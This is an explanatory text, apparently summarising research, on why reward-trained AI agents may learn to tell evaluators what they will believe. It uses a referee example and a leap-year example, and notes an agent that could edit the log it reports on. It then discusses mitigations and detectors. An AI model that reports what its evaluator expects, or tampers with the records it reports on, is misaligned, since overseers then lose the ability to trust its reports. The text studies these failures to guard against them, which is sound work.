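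Random errors in the review needn't change this. If it misjudges 10% of calls at random, the confident referee expects an average reward of 0.89 for saying what he believes and 0.11 for saying the opposite. But if the reviewers always favour the home team in close cases and the referee has noticed, he gets the most reward in those cases by ruling for the home team, whatever he believes. The paper proves that an agent that maximises its reward will be dishonest when its evaluator makes errors that the agent can learn to predict. The agent becomes an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer that the evaluator will believe.

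The main theorem is about evaluators that make no errors during training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose the repair agent has to say whether a program gives the right number of days in February. The engineer who marks its answers thinks that every fourth year is a leap year. The training questions only cover 2001 to 2099, when this rule is correct, so all the engineer's marks are correct.

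An honest agent and an evaluation simulator would give the same answers to every training question and earn the same rewards. They differ only when someone asks about a program that returns 29 days for February 2100. The honest agent, if it knows the full leap-year rule, says the program is wrong, while the simulator says it is right because the engineer would think so. Training based only on answers and rewards can't distinguish these agents, so it may produce either one.

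An agent's answer about 2100 doesn't show what it believes either. An agent that calls the program correct may be knowingly repeating the engineer's mistake, or it may share that mistake and be answering honestly.

The theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but doesn't estimate how likely this is. It assumes that, as far as the developers know, training could produce any agent that earns the highest reward. If training starts from a model with honest habits, or naturally favours direct answers over predictions of the evaluator, honesty may be much more likely. But the developers would need a reason other than the rewards to believe this.

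An agent has a reason to be honest as long as someone reviews its answers and rewards it accordingly. A deployed model may get no reward for its answers, so its honesty depends on what it learned earlier. The paper's theorems about capable agents and predictable errors also assume that an agent's answer affects only its reward, not the facts it reports on. This assumption fails in real work when, for example, a repair agent can edit the log it reports on.

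One attempt to make honest generalisation more likely, *Split Personality Training* (2026), trains a separate persona within the model to report honestly on the model's answers. The training data draws on information that an outside reviewer of the answers wouldn't have, such as whether a biased or an unbiased hidden instruction led to each answer. The persona therefore can't succeed just by predicting what a reviewer would say. But the developers supplied those instructions, so the training still covers only facts that somebody knows.

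*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under several levels of oversight quality, aiming for it to answer in deployment as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. If even the best evaluator used in training makes mistakes, the model must generalise correctly to a better evaluator than any it saw in training.

### What more checking can change

Extra checks help most when they cover something the existing checks miss. In the two-quality example with λ = 0.8, suppose the developers add hidden tests for other years and give them half the weight of the visible ones. The agent then spends 26 minutes on those years instead of 4, and the value of its work rises from 11.8 to 13.7, close to the ideal of 14.1. A correctly marked question about 2100 would distinguish the honest agent from the simulator, while a thousand more questions about 2001 to 2099 would not. Longer time limits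 and larger samples also make mistakes less likely, and developers can estimate the extra time and sampling required.

No gate can judge every possible program correctly, however much checking it does. Developers can avoid needing such a gate by restricting which changes the agent may make, or by accepting that the system will reject some good changes.

When no evaluator can answer a question, developers can only rely on how the agent generalises from questions they can check, or look for evidence inside the model. If they fit a detector of the model's internal activity only to cases that people judge correctly, it may learn to recognise what people would believe instead of what the model believes, because both could fit those cases.
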